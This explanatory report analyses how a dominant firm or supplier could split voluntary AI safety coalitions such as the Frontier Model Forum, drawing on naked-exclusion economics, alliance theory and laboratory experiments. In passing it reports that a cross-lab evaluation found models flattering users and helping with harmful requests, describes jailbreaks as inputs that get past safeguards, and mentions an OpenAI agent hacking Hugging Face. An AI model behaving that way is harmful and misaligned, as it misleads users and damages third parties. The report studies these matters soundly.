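# How a dominant firm can split an industry coalition on AI safety standards

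## What do AI developers share when they cooperate on safety, and what counts as a split?

A coalition on AI safety standards is a group of companies that agree to share safety tests, information or rules while they compete for customers. Membership is usually voluntary, so a richer or better-placed company can give members a reason to leave. In one version of this, which economists call divide and conquer, the powerful party makes a generous offer to a few members, and the rest settle for less because they see the group shrinking. Whether anything like this has happened among AI developers is an open question, partly because "split" can describe several different events.

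In this report, a dominant firm is one whose size, money or control of a needed input lets it offer or threaten more than the other companies can. A separate deal is an agreement that firm makes with one or a few members outside the coalition. A split happens when the coalition loses members or its common rules because some members took a separate deal.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main example of safety cooperation among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (published on Google's blog), they promised joint safety research, common best practices and secure channels for sharing information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members two years later, when the Forum's executive director testified before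 a committee of the US Congress (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling them, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside safety research, take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely used for at least twelve months. The definition is deliberately loose, so a company some months behind the leader still qualifies.

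The Frontier Model Forum is tiny compared with its members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. This money comes from members' fees, or about $500,000 each for 2025 if split evenly. Each member has one board seat. The Forum has work streams on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and the safety frameworks that developers write for their most capable models. By mid-2026 its *Updates* page also listed a nuclear stream. The Forum now also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research with $12 million from the four founders and several philanthropic donors.

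### What the members share

Test methods are the easiest thing to share. SecureBio, one of the fund's grantees, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with photographs and micrographs that measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Developers' safety teams can use the test without limiting anyone else's use of it, and a company that runs it on its own model doesn't have to disclose the score.

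Test results are more sensitive to share, especially when a rival produces them. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Each company reached the other's models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the tests could run. Anthropic's most labour-intensive tool was an AI agent that staged thousands of simulated conversations with the model being tested, and a Claude model then scored them. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than they expected to help with plainly harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some tendency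 to flatter users.

In the exercise, Anthropic's researchers avoided precise comparisons between the companies because they knew their own models better and could not run tests that need a model's private reasoning. All the models were already on the market, so either company could have bought ordinary access without asking. Cooperation added relaxed filters and a chance to correct misunderstandings before publication.

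Reports of threats and flaws are the Forum's own speciality. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model
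- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards and planning responses to incidents, but not improving commercial products. The Forum keeps the terms this strict to protect trust, because it believes sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear that a disclosure will lead to a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss.

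How much members have shared is hard to judge. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and this had helped them improve their systems, but the Forum gave no counts or specific cases. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which somebody trains a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one against its owner's terms. US officials have reportedly estimated that this costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. Cooperation of this kind would probably continue even if no member cared about safety, because it protects every participant's revenue.

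Standards for when a model needs more safeguards burden members the most. All six have published a framework under which the company adds safeguards or holds a model back if the model has certain dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares their biological thresholds and finds a common core, which is whether the model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The companies use different baselines, though. Anthropic measured the help against online resources from 2023, OpenAI against the tools of 2021, and Amazon against other publicly available research or tools. The six also have no agreed measure of "significant", so each company uses its own judgement. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, with both companies still within the consensus.

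These arrangements bind members only weakly. The Forum's public membership terms include no penalty for ignoring them and no procedure for expelling a member, and they don't let the Forum order a member to run a test, hand over a result or delay a release. The board consists of the members' own executives. The three-year funding commitment comes closest to binding members, but half a million dollars a year would not keep any of these companies in a group it wanted to leave.

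### Free riding, club benefits and two kinds of standard

If the Forum cannot compel its members to cooperate, they need another reason to do so, because each firm can free ride, which means benefiting from others' safety work without doing its share. The usual remedy is a club benefit, something that only members receive. The information-sharing agreement is a club benefit because the Forum restricted it to member firms, but the 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page are not, because anyone can read them.

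The incentive to free ride depends on the kind of standard. A compatibility standard is a technical rule that lets products work together, so each firm gains when others adopt it. Following a safety standard is a burden for each firm, and it protects others as well as the firm itself.

Suppose six firms can each follow a safety rule at a cost of 10, and each firm that follows it gives all six, itself included, a benefit of 3. If all six comply, each gets 18 − 10 = 8. A firm that drops out while the other five comply gets 15. If all six drop out, each gets 0. More generally, if compliance costs a firm *c* and gives every firm a benefit of *b*, a firm gains *c* − *b* (here 7) by dropping out, however many others comply. The *n* firms are still better off if all comply than if none do, as long as *nb* is greater than *c*.

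If the standard is instead a compatibility rule, such as a common plug, adopting it also costs 10 and is worth 3 per adopter, but only to firms that adopt it. With all six in, each again gets 8. A firm that drops out gets 0, so nobody wants to. With only three adopters, each would get 9 − 10 = −1, so the standard needs at least four.

A dominant firm has to win over three of the six firms to break the plug standard, and the other three then abandon it on their own. It may not have to do anything to break the safety rule, because every member already has a reason to leave. If each member of the safety coalition also receives a club benefit worth 8, a member gets 16 and a firm that leaves gets 15, so each member gains 1 by staying. Any separate deal worth more than 1 to a member is then enough to make it leave, although its departure reduces the payoff of each of the other five by 3.

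Contests over technical formats and connectors are good evidence on how the rest of a group follows once enough members have switched. They are much weaker evidence on whether firms will keep paying to follow a rule that mostly protects other people. The voluntary safety codes of hazardous industries are a closer match for that question. A firm may also abandon a safety rule because of ordinary free riding, with no dominant firm involved.

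Real AI standards mix the two kinds. A common test method is somewhat like a plug standard, since scores are easier to compare when everybody uses the same test. Thresholds are safety standards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a trade-off in applying them. A developer can measure a model's risk against a fixed historical baseline, which "could handicap development" if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only the risk its model adds to what is already available, which invites "risk creep". Under the second method, one company that releases a riskier model loosens the limit for every company still following the rule. The common rule can then weaken even if all six members stay in the Forum.

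In February 2026 the Forum planned to pilot information sharing with frontier developers outside the group. That would probably be good for safety, but it would also make membership a little less valuable.

### Four events that look like a split

The most obvious event to consider is a member leaving. This has not happened at the Forum, which still has its four founders and the two companies that joined later. A departure would count as a split only if a separate arrangement had caused it, since a company might also leave because its lawyers were nervous or because it had stopped building frontier models.

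A member can also free ride by staying in the coalition and ignoring its rules. This is part of a split only if a separate deal lies behind it, such as a supplier offering a developer scarce chips in return for a quicker release. Outsiders would struggle to spot this kind of free riding in the Forum's case, because each company decides what counts as "significant", and a breach can look the same as an honest difference of judgement.

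A rival coalition is a second group with its own rules, formed alongside or against the first. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The alliance is meant to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. Its website lists more than 100 companies, including Microsoft but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Microsoft therefore belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, which is a split only if it gives up a Forum commitment for the sake of the alliance. Overlapping membership is becoming normal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, judging by The Information's *Google, OpenAI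 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The last event is a coalition that may never have formed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to make their mutual testing legally binding. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and would keep none of the other's data. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, SBS's Korean account of the same story, cites a person who knew of the talks and was unsure whether the companies had concluded the deal before the July hack. If the deal fell through, there was no coalition to split. A dominant firm could in principle stop a group from forming by signing up a key participant first, but antitrust risk may be a simpler explanation here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading developers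 could break antitrust law, and SBS reports that paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action in September 2026 after he and other AI executives spoke in favour of pacing development together.

### Who could be dominant?

No single AI developer is clearly dominant. According to Meserole, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, at the start of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. But in cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate per token on a range of autonomous tasks. Scores are only a rough measure of a firm's power to offer rivals benefits or threaten them, but a firm is poorly placed to dictate terms if the lead changes hands within months.

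Suppliers could more plausibly split a coalition. Every large developer needs chips and data centres, and a company that sells them can offer or withhold discounts and priority access. Nvidia is the most obvious candidate among chip makers. It has founded its own coalition, but founding one is very different from using supply to break up another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a more awkward position because they sell cloud computing to other AI developers, some of which sit with them on the Forum's board.

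A very large buyer could also split the coalition. A government that buys AI for its ministries and armed forces could favour developers that accept its own safety terms. It can also deal with companies directly, as the Trump administration did with the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the signatories in December 2026. A government is not a firm, and its terms might be stricter than the coalition's, but members would face much the same pull, because an outsider has something they want and is willing to deal with them one at a time.

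## Why can one firm break up a group that all its members would rather keep?

An outsider can leave every member of a coalition worse off, without deceiving anyone, by dealing with them one at a time. Each member compares its offer with the value of staying, which depends on how many others stay. If enough of them are about to leave, staying is worth nothing, so even a tiny payment is worth taking. Economists worked this out by studying a monopolist that wants to keep a rival out of its market.

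### Naked exclusion

Suppose a monopolist asks its customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from anyone else. From the 1950s, Chicago School scholars argued that this could not be a profitable way to shut out a rival. A customer that signs gives up the lower prices that competition would bring, so it wants compensation. But monopoly pricing costs customers more than it earns the seller, because customers buy less at the high price and both sides lose those sales. The monopolist therefore cannot afford to compensate every customer, and if customers sign anyway, the contract probably has some legitimate use.

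Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) pointed out in *Naked Exclusion* that a monopolist can keep a rival out without signing up every customer. In their opening example, there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 to be viable, so it stays away once 86 have signed and only 14 are left. A customer that expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so it will sign for almost nothing. They call exclusion "naked" when nobody offers an efficiency justification for it. One of their court examples is Alcoa, which had electricity companies promise not to supply rival aluminium makers.

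The same argument applies if we replace the rival seller with a coalition, and the 15 customers with the coalition's quorum, the smallest number of members with which it still works. A coalition of *N* members with a quorum of *q* fails after *N* − *q* + 1 departures, which is again 86 when *N* is 100 and *q* is 15. A member is pivotal if its departure would take the coalition below the quorum. A pivotal member can save the coalition by refusing an offer, so it won't leave unless the offer covers its full loss, but a member that can't save the coalition has no reason to hold out for that much.

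Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, showed that exclusive contracts, takeover bids and debt restructurings follow the same pattern. One party makes offers to many others, and each acceptance changes what the rest stand to gain. If the offers are public and acceptances hurt those who haven't accepted, more people accept than would be best for everyone involved, taken together. The party making the offers profits from this because each acceptance lowers what the next person can get by refusing.

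### A coalition of four

Four firms share reports about threats to their models. Sharing is worth 10 to each of them as long as a quorum of three takes part. A firm that leaves loses this benefit. A large outside firm gains 15 if the coalition collapses. The coalition is worth 40 to its members, so the five firms together are better off if it survives.

Suppose the large firm announces all its offers publicly at once, and the members can talk before they answer. The firm needs two members to leave. One will leave for 10 (strictly, slightly more). The remaining three are then exactly a quorum, so each is pivotal and a second departure costs another 10. The firm can't save money by offering those three a token payment, because they can agree to refuse, and each does better by keeping that agreement if the other two do. The total of 20 is more than the firm would gain, so it gives up. In general,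 the price is (*N* − *q* + 1) × *v*, where *v* is the benefit to each member.

Now suppose the firm approaches the members one at a time and makes each a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone sees each answer, and no one can change it later. The first member's best choice depends on what would happen after a refusal, so the analysis has to start with the last member's decision.

| Members left to approach | Departures still needed | What the next member can achieve by refusing | Cost to the firm |
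|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | It saves the coalition, so it holds out for its full loss | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | Nothing, because the firm will buy the last member for 10 | Almost nothing |
| 2 | 2 | It saves the coalition, and so could the last member | 20, so the firm gives up |
| 3 | 2 | It saves the coalition, because the firm then faces the row above | 10 for this member, almost nothing for the next |
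| 4 | 2 | Nothing, because the firm will still break the coalition for 10 | Almost nothing |

Suppose the first member refuses because it wants to save the coalition. Three members are left and the firm still needs two. The second member knows that if it also refuses, the firm would have to pay 20 for the last two and would give up, so it can demand 10. The firm pays, since it expects to get the third member for almost nothing and to gain 15. The coalition collapses, and the first member has lost its benefit and received no payment. A first member that foresees this accepts the token payment. The firm then needs only one more departure and has three members left to approach, so the second member accepts a token payment for much the same reason.

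The firm has now broken up a coalition worth 40 for almost nothing. It never pays the last member 10, but the collapse must be worth enough to the firm that it would. If the collapse were worth only 9, the firm would not buy the last member. The member before that would then be pivotal too, as would every earlier member, and the coalition would survive. Any gain above 10 is enough for the firm to break the coalition, even though the simultaneous offers would have cost 20.

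Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger version. A monopolist needs 90 of its 100 customers to sign. Keeping the rival out would earn it 10 from each customer and cost each customer 14. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260 and exclusion would bring in only 1,000, so the monopolist would lose money by paying them all. But if 70 have already signed, compensating another 20 would cost 280 and exclusion would bring in 300 from the 30 who haven't signed, so the monopolist would go ahead. The next 10 customers therefore can't stop it by refusing, and they sign for nothing. The same reasoning applies to the first 70.

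Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in 2000. *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022) reports their main results. With identical customers, one-at-a-time offers succeed whenever simultaneous offers would, and also in some cases where simultaneous offers would cost too much. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accepted the corrections in their reply, *Naked Exclusion* (2000), and stressed that the Chicago School is normally right and that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions.

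### What changes the result

If the four members sign a contract under which nobody can leave without the consent of the other three, the firm has to buy all four consents. That costs 40, so it gives up. An ordinary promise to refuse doesn't work when the firm makes its offers one at a time, because the second member it approaches does slightly better by accepting a little over 10 than by keeping its promise.

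The firm can make commitments too. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, notes that a firm able to make each payment depend on what others do can usually get everything it wants. In the four-member example, it could promise 11 to any member that leaves if at most one other member leaves, and 1 to each leaver if more do. A member that expects the coalition to survive gets 11 by leaving and 10 by staying. A member that expects two or more others to leave gets 1 by leaving and nothing by staying. Leaving is better either way, so all four leave, even if they talk beforehand, and the firm pays 4. The scheme requires members to believe that the firm would pay out 22 if exactly two left, although it would then lose money.

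**A quorum of four.** Requiring all four members to take part makes the coalition easier to break, because the firm needs only one of them to leave. It pays 10 and makes a profit of 5, even when it makes its offers simultaneously and the members can talk to each other. With a quorum of two, the firm would have to pay 30, or 20 if it approached members one at a time, and it gives up in both cases.

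**Members may leave because they fear that others will.** Suppose the firm offers each member 1 to leave, all at the same time, and the members cannot talk to one another. Each does better to stay if it expects the others to stay (10 rather than 1), and to leave if it expects them to leave (1 rather than nothing). Both outcomes are stable, so the firm only needs to make members expect the others to leave. Rasmusen and colleagues suggest that it could set a short deadline, so that members have no time to confer, and that the offer itself could cause alarm, since a member may reason that the firm would not make it unless it expected to succeed. They add that exclusion is unlikely if the customers can easily communicate.

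Keeping offers secret partly protects the members. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) found that a firm may make divide-and-conquer offers in equilibrium when everybody can see them, but not when each member sees only its own offer and has "passive beliefs". A member with passive beliefs that receives a surprising offer still assumes that the others received the offers it expected them to receive.

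The four-member example illustrates why. Call the members A, B, C and D, and suppose everyone expects the firm to pay A and B 10 each. C and D then think the coalition is finished and will leave for a token payment. The firm can secretly skip A and B and pay C and D to leave instead, for almost nothing. The members can work this out, so they can't reasonably expect the two generous offers that the plan needs. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, had found the same failure for exclusive contracts. It also occurs under "wary" beliefs, where a buyer assumes the firm has made the others whatever offers suit the firm best, given the buyer's own offer.

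If the members expect the coalition to hold, secrecy therefore raises the price back to 20 and the firm gives up. But a member that believes two others have already left will still accept a token payment, and a firm that gains more than 20 can pay two members in full. Even so, Landeo and Spier (2008) found in *Naked Exclusion* that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude in the laboratory.

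In the example, the firm approaches each member once. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) also considers a firm that can approach the same member again. The agents in the model (here, the coalition's members) always coordinate as well as they can, and an agent who hasn't signed does better when more of the others haven't signed either. The firm first makes good offers to several agents at once, then much worse offers to the rest, one at a time. If it can return to the same agent, the agents can sometimes hold out for a long time, but they eventually give in.

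### Which member does the firm buy first?

Real members differ in how much they value a coalition, which can make it cheaper to break. Suppose the four members value it at 4, 8, 12 and 16, still 40 in total. With simultaneous offers, the firm now pays 4 and 8 to the two least interested members. The total of 12 is less than 15, so the coalition collapses, although it would have survived with four equal members.

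Chan proves a general version of this ranking. The firm offers the first member enough to make leaving worthwhile whatever the others do, the second enough to make leaving worthwhile given that the first has left, and so on down the list. This scheme is the firm's best choice unless it is fairly optimistic about how members will behave when several outcomes are possible. Earlier work had derived such offers only for firms that were maximally pessimistic or nearly so, so Chan's result makes the offers a more plausible prediction.

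Which members the firm targets first depends on whether those who leave lose the group's benefit. If they keep it, as with clean air, the firm starts with the members that value it least, regardless of their importance to the group. In Chan's example, an employer who pays workers not to join a union starts with those who would gain little from it or who earn low wages, not necessarily the most influential. If leavers lose the benefit, the firm starts with the members that value it least relative to how much they contribute. Being well connected within the group doesn't make the firm target a member sooner, because a well-connected member gives a lot to the others but also gets a lot from them.

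The obvious target in a group that shares threat reports only among its members is therefore a developer that has a lot of useful information and little need for anyone else's. In a group with a safety rule that also protects outsiders, the obvious target is the developer that cares least about the rule or is shortest of money. The ranking for this second case assumes that one member's departure always makes another's cheaper to bring about, or always more expensive, whatever the other members do. That assumption fails if the group has a sharp quorum and leavers keep the benefit, because the departure that brings the group down to its quorum makes the next one expensive and the one after that free.

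This only works if the firm can treat members differently. If it had to offer all four equal members the same amount, it would have to offer 10 each, and all four would accept, at a total cost of 40. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) found more generally that when people are keener to accept the more others accept, a ban on unequal offers reduces the number of acceptances. So does a ban on steering everybody towards the outcome the firm prefers. Both bans typically reduce the total loss as well.

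One-at-a-time offers can fail if one member is very large. Chen and Zápal consider customers so big that a rival would enter the market for their business alone. However many small customers have already signed, such a customer won't sign unless the monopolist compensates it in full. As a result, the rival often enters. The small customers may still have signed without compensation, so they bear the loss even though the rival entered. The equivalent in a safety coalition is a member whose laboratory or test data would keep the group useful even if everyone else left.

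### What the study of alliances adds

Military alliances lose members in similar ways. Political scientists call an attempt to split one, or to stop it from forming, a wedge strategy.

The fear in the four-member example resembles one that Glenn Snyder described in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Snyder wrote that states worry about both abandonment, in which allies desert them or fail to help, and entrapment, in which allies drag them into a conflict they don't care about. A state that binds itself more closely to its allies reduces the first risk but increases the second. A developer in a safety coalition could have both fears. It might hold back a model while the others quietly settle with a supplier, or it might be bound by a rule that suits a rival better. A firm that wants to split the coalition can exploit either fear instead of offering a larger payment.

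Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), explained why large members of NATO carried a disproportionate share of its costs. Defence protects all the allies, but the largest has the most to protect. It therefore pays for a lot of defence for its own sake, which leaves the smaller allies little reason to add much. If safety work follows the same pattern, the coalition members that are cheapest to buy off are also those whose departure matters least. A dominant firm that buys off two or three of them may only annoy the member that does most of the safety work.

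*Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford, 2011) examines how to win over an ally that does matter. It argues that the wedge strategies with large effects are those that use concessions and other inducements to detach a potential enemy. In one case, Germany's 1939 offer to the Soviet Union led to a non-aggression pact and kept the Soviets out of a coalition with Britain and France. In the other, Britain made concessions to Italy in the late 1930s to keep it away from Germany, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940, so inducements can fail when the other side has more to offer.

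Crawford calls the ability to outbid the other side "reward power". *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022), a summary of a seminar at an American defence research organisation, reports his advice that a would-be divider ask whether it can beat its adversary on the issues that matter most to the target, and whether it can deliver the reward by itself and reasonably soon. A supplier of scarce chips could probably do all of this with most AI developers, but a rival developer offering joint research might not be able to. Crawford also suggests that a modest aim sometimes works better than an ambitious one, and that the divider could merely neutralise the target. In a safety coalition, a neutralised member might keep its seat but stop pushing for stricter thresholds.

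The seminar also covered a study of six attempts by China and Russia to pull American allies away between 2013 and 2021. Only Russia's military sales to Turkey clearly worked. China's pressure on Australia backfired and pushed it closer to the United States. The researchers concluded that rewards generally work better than threats. That seems plausible, but six cases is a small sample, and Lee reports that both countries often turned to threats after rewards had failed. Threats may look worse partly because the countries used them on the most stubborn targets.

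Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputes the general claim that threats drive enemies closer together, because in many historical cases they did not. He argues that states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they perceive a grave danger. In the four-member example, a threat to withdraw something worth 10 works as well as a payment of 10, and it costs the firm nothing if the member believes it and leaves the coalition. This calculation leaves out the resentment that a threat can cause, as probably happened with Australia.

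In Crawford's view, NATO's unanimity rule lets even one weak member block a decision by the whole alliance, so a rival gains a lot by winning over just one. This resembles the result for a quorum of four. An AI safety group that needed every member's agreement to tighten a threshold would have the same weakness, even if no member left.

### Bribes, penalties and blocked communication

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, try to sort out the many meanings of that phrase. They consider two games and an outsider who would lose if the players cooperated. In an earlier version of the paper (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009), the outsider's tactics include bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication between the players.

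In a game called the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone, so each should join the stag hunt only if they trust the others to do so. The four-member coalition's situation is close to this. Its members want the same outcome and mainly need reassurance about each other, so blocking their communication is especially useful to the dominant firm.

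The other game is a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat with no fixed end. In a single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but the prospect of later rounds can keep them cooperating. This repeated game fits a safety rule better. In the earlier example of six firms, suppose the payoffs are yearly, with 8 for each firm if all comply and 15 for one that drops out. Suppose also that the others respond to a dropout by abandoning the rule for good, and that each firm values next year's payoff at 60% of this year's. Complying forever is then worth 8 + 4.8 + 2.88 and so on, for a total of 20. Dropping out is worth 15, so every firm complies.

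The margin is only 5, however, so paying one firm 6 is enough to end a rule worth 120 to the six firms together. A supplier could also wipe out the margin by penalizing compliance, since charging every compliant firm an extra 2 a year would reduce the value of complying to 15. Blocking communication also does harm, because firms that can't see whether the others are complying can't respond when one of them stops.

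The tactics are not inherently harmful or beneficial, and dividing a group benefits society in some conditions. Posner and colleagues apply their analysis to antitrust law, among other fields.

### How well AI developers fit

The most important condition in the four-member example is that the outside firm gains more from a collapse than one member loses. Nobody has published figures for either amount for AI developers. A chip maker might not gain much if the Frontier Model Forum closed, since the Forum doesn't limit how many chips anyone buys. It would have much more to gain from breaking up a coalition that agreed to slow down training.

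The Forum also has no obvious quorum. Its work on test methods would probably lose value gradually as members left, rather than stop suddenly when membership fell to three or four. The theory therefore fits the Forum less well, because Rasmusen and colleagues found that exclusion fails when the rival can survive on a single customer. It fits a mutual testing agreement between two developers much better, because the agreement needs both of them and an outsider has to buy off only one.

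The example also assumes that a firm loses the benefit when it leaves, which is about right for confidential threat reports but not for a safety rule. If the four firms were following a safety rule, one could leave and save the cost of complying, yet still benefit as long as the other three complied. Free riding would then shrink the group to its quorum of three before the large firm made any offer. The large firm could break up the group by paying 10 for one more departure, even if the remaining three talked to each other.

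Members would see some of each other's moves but not all of them. A departure from a group of six famous companies would be news within hours, as the one-at-a-time story requires. The terms of a cloud or chip contract are usually confidential, so the results on secret offers are also relevant. A collapse through pure misunderstanding seems unlikely, because executives who sit on the same board can easily ask each other what is going on. A joint refusal to deal with a supplier would protect the members best, but it is harder to arrange because competitors who agree to one may be breaking antitrust law.

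Take-it-or-leave-it offers are a more realistic assumption for small customers than for companies like Google or Microsoft. Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if customers can bargain when the monopolist approaches them one at a time, the crucial ones might demand its entire gain. A pivotal member of the four-firm coalition could likewise hold out for nearly 15 instead of 10. Smaller developers that depend on one supplier have much less room to bargain.

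In the basic model the customers don't compete with each other, but AI developers do. A supplier can therefore win over a member partly by giving it an advantage over the others, such as early access to a new chip, which may be worth more to the member than it costs the supplier. Competition also gives each member some reason to welcome the others' losses, which makes the coalition more fragile than the example suggests.

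The firm's ability to split the coalition cheaply by approaching members one at a time also depends on the members reasoning several steps ahead. The first member gives in because it has worked out what the second would do if the first refused, which depends on what the second expects of the third and fourth. An executive who doesn't reason that far ahead, or who doubts that the others do, might refuse. The firm would then have to pay 10 to somebody, and if the next member also refused, the firm would have to pay 20 or give up.

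## What happens when people play this game in a laboratory?

In laboratory versions of the game, the seller shuts out its rival (called exclusion) more often than not, but almost never for a token payment. Economists run these experiments partly because firms negotiate contracts in private, so outsiders rarely see which offers buyers reject. One participant plays the seller and others play buyers, who represent the coalition's members. Exclusion represents the coalition's collapse.

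There aren't many of these experiments. *Manufacturers’ Dilemma Falling into Exclusive-Offer Competition* (Kitamura, Matsushima and colleagues, 2025) lists only four earlier ones on naked exclusion, two of them run by Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier.

### Offers made together and offers made in turn

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, ran this game with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each group had one seller and two buyers. The rival needed both buyers, so the seller could keep it out by signing up only one. If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If at least one accepted, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment it had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus those payments.

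Exclusion therefore cost each buyer 335 and was worth 450 to the seller, who could afford to compensate one buyer in full but not both. It also reduced the three players' total earnings from 1,050 to 830.

Students kept the same role for 20 rounds, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each round. The instructions used neutral labels and never mentioned a rival. Each student played only one of four versions:

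| How the seller made offers | Students | Exclusion predicted | Exclusion observed | Total payment predicted | Average total payment observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers, at the same time | 45 | 0–100% | 53% | 0–450 | 286 |
| Different offers allowed, at the same time | 54 | 100% | 59% | 0–336 | 254 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer public | 45 | 100% | 81% | 0–1 | 248 |
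| One buyer after the other, first offer secret | 54 | 100% | 74% | 0–1 | 261 |

The payments are in points and cover only the rounds in which exclusion succeeded.

Being able to make unequal offers barely helped the seller by itself, since the difference between 53% and 59% is not statistically significant. Approaching the buyers one after the other did help. The second buyer always knew whether the first had signed, and also seeing the first buyer's offer made little difference.

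In an earlier run of the experiment, by contrast, approaching buyers in turn raised exclusion only if the first offer was secret. The students in that run had all played the equal-offer version first, and Boone and colleagues suspect that those who had done well by refusing together expected to do so again. They treat the later data as the better evidence, but Landeo's (2015) review of this research, *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, reports the earlier result. If Boone and colleagues' explanation is right, a coalition with a record of cooperation should be harder to split than a new one.

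### Buyers refuse small payments

In theory, the first buyer should sign for a single point, because the seller can always win over the second buyer for 336. But when the first offer was public, no student playing the first buyer accepted 35 points or less. First buyers accepted 43% of offers between 36 and 135, 63% of those between 136 and 235, and 82% of those between 236 and 335. Sellers seem to have understood this, since their first offers averaged 182 points.

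Holding out was also fairly sensible, because sellers often didn't respond to a refusal as the theory predicts. With public offers, only 64% of them then offered the second buyer more than 335 points. Second buyers rejected a quarter of those offers, even though accepting would have earned them more. Overall, when the first buyer refused, the second signed only 51% of the time. Refusing therefore gave the first buyer a 49% chance of earning an extra 335 points, worth about 164 on average, so it did better on average to refuse any offer below that.

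The second buyer's refusals are harder to explain as self-interest, but the buyer gave up little by refusing. When the seller won over a second buyer after a first refusal, it paid about 350 on average, which left that buyer only about 15 points better off than if it had refused. By giving up those points, a buyer could deprive the seller of about 100.

Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, and proposers offer more when they expect this.

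They also show that an even split of the gains from each deal would produce first offers of about the observed size. After the first buyer has refused, the seller and the second buyer together earn 665 with a deal and 550 without one. If they share the extra 115 equally, the seller ends up with 107.5. The seller and the first buyer also earn 665 together with a deal, but only 272.5 without one (107.5 for the seller and 165 for the buyer). Half the difference is 196, so this is the predicted first offer, and it is close to the observed averages of 182 (public) and 186 (secret). The calculation is less accurate for the second buyer, because it predicts an offer of 392.5 after a refusal and sellers offered far less.

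Landeo and Spier found similar resistance in a related experiment on contracts that charge a buyer damages for switching to a rival. Sellers extracted less of the rival's profit than theory predicts, according to an earlier version of the review (Landeo 2012). Dislike of inequality played at most a small part. The better explanation was that players had a target share in mind, based partly on ideas of fairness, and turned down profitable offers that fell well short of it. A coalition member might likewise reject a token payment as an insult, even if it expected the group to collapse anyway.

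### Buyers give in when they could have held out

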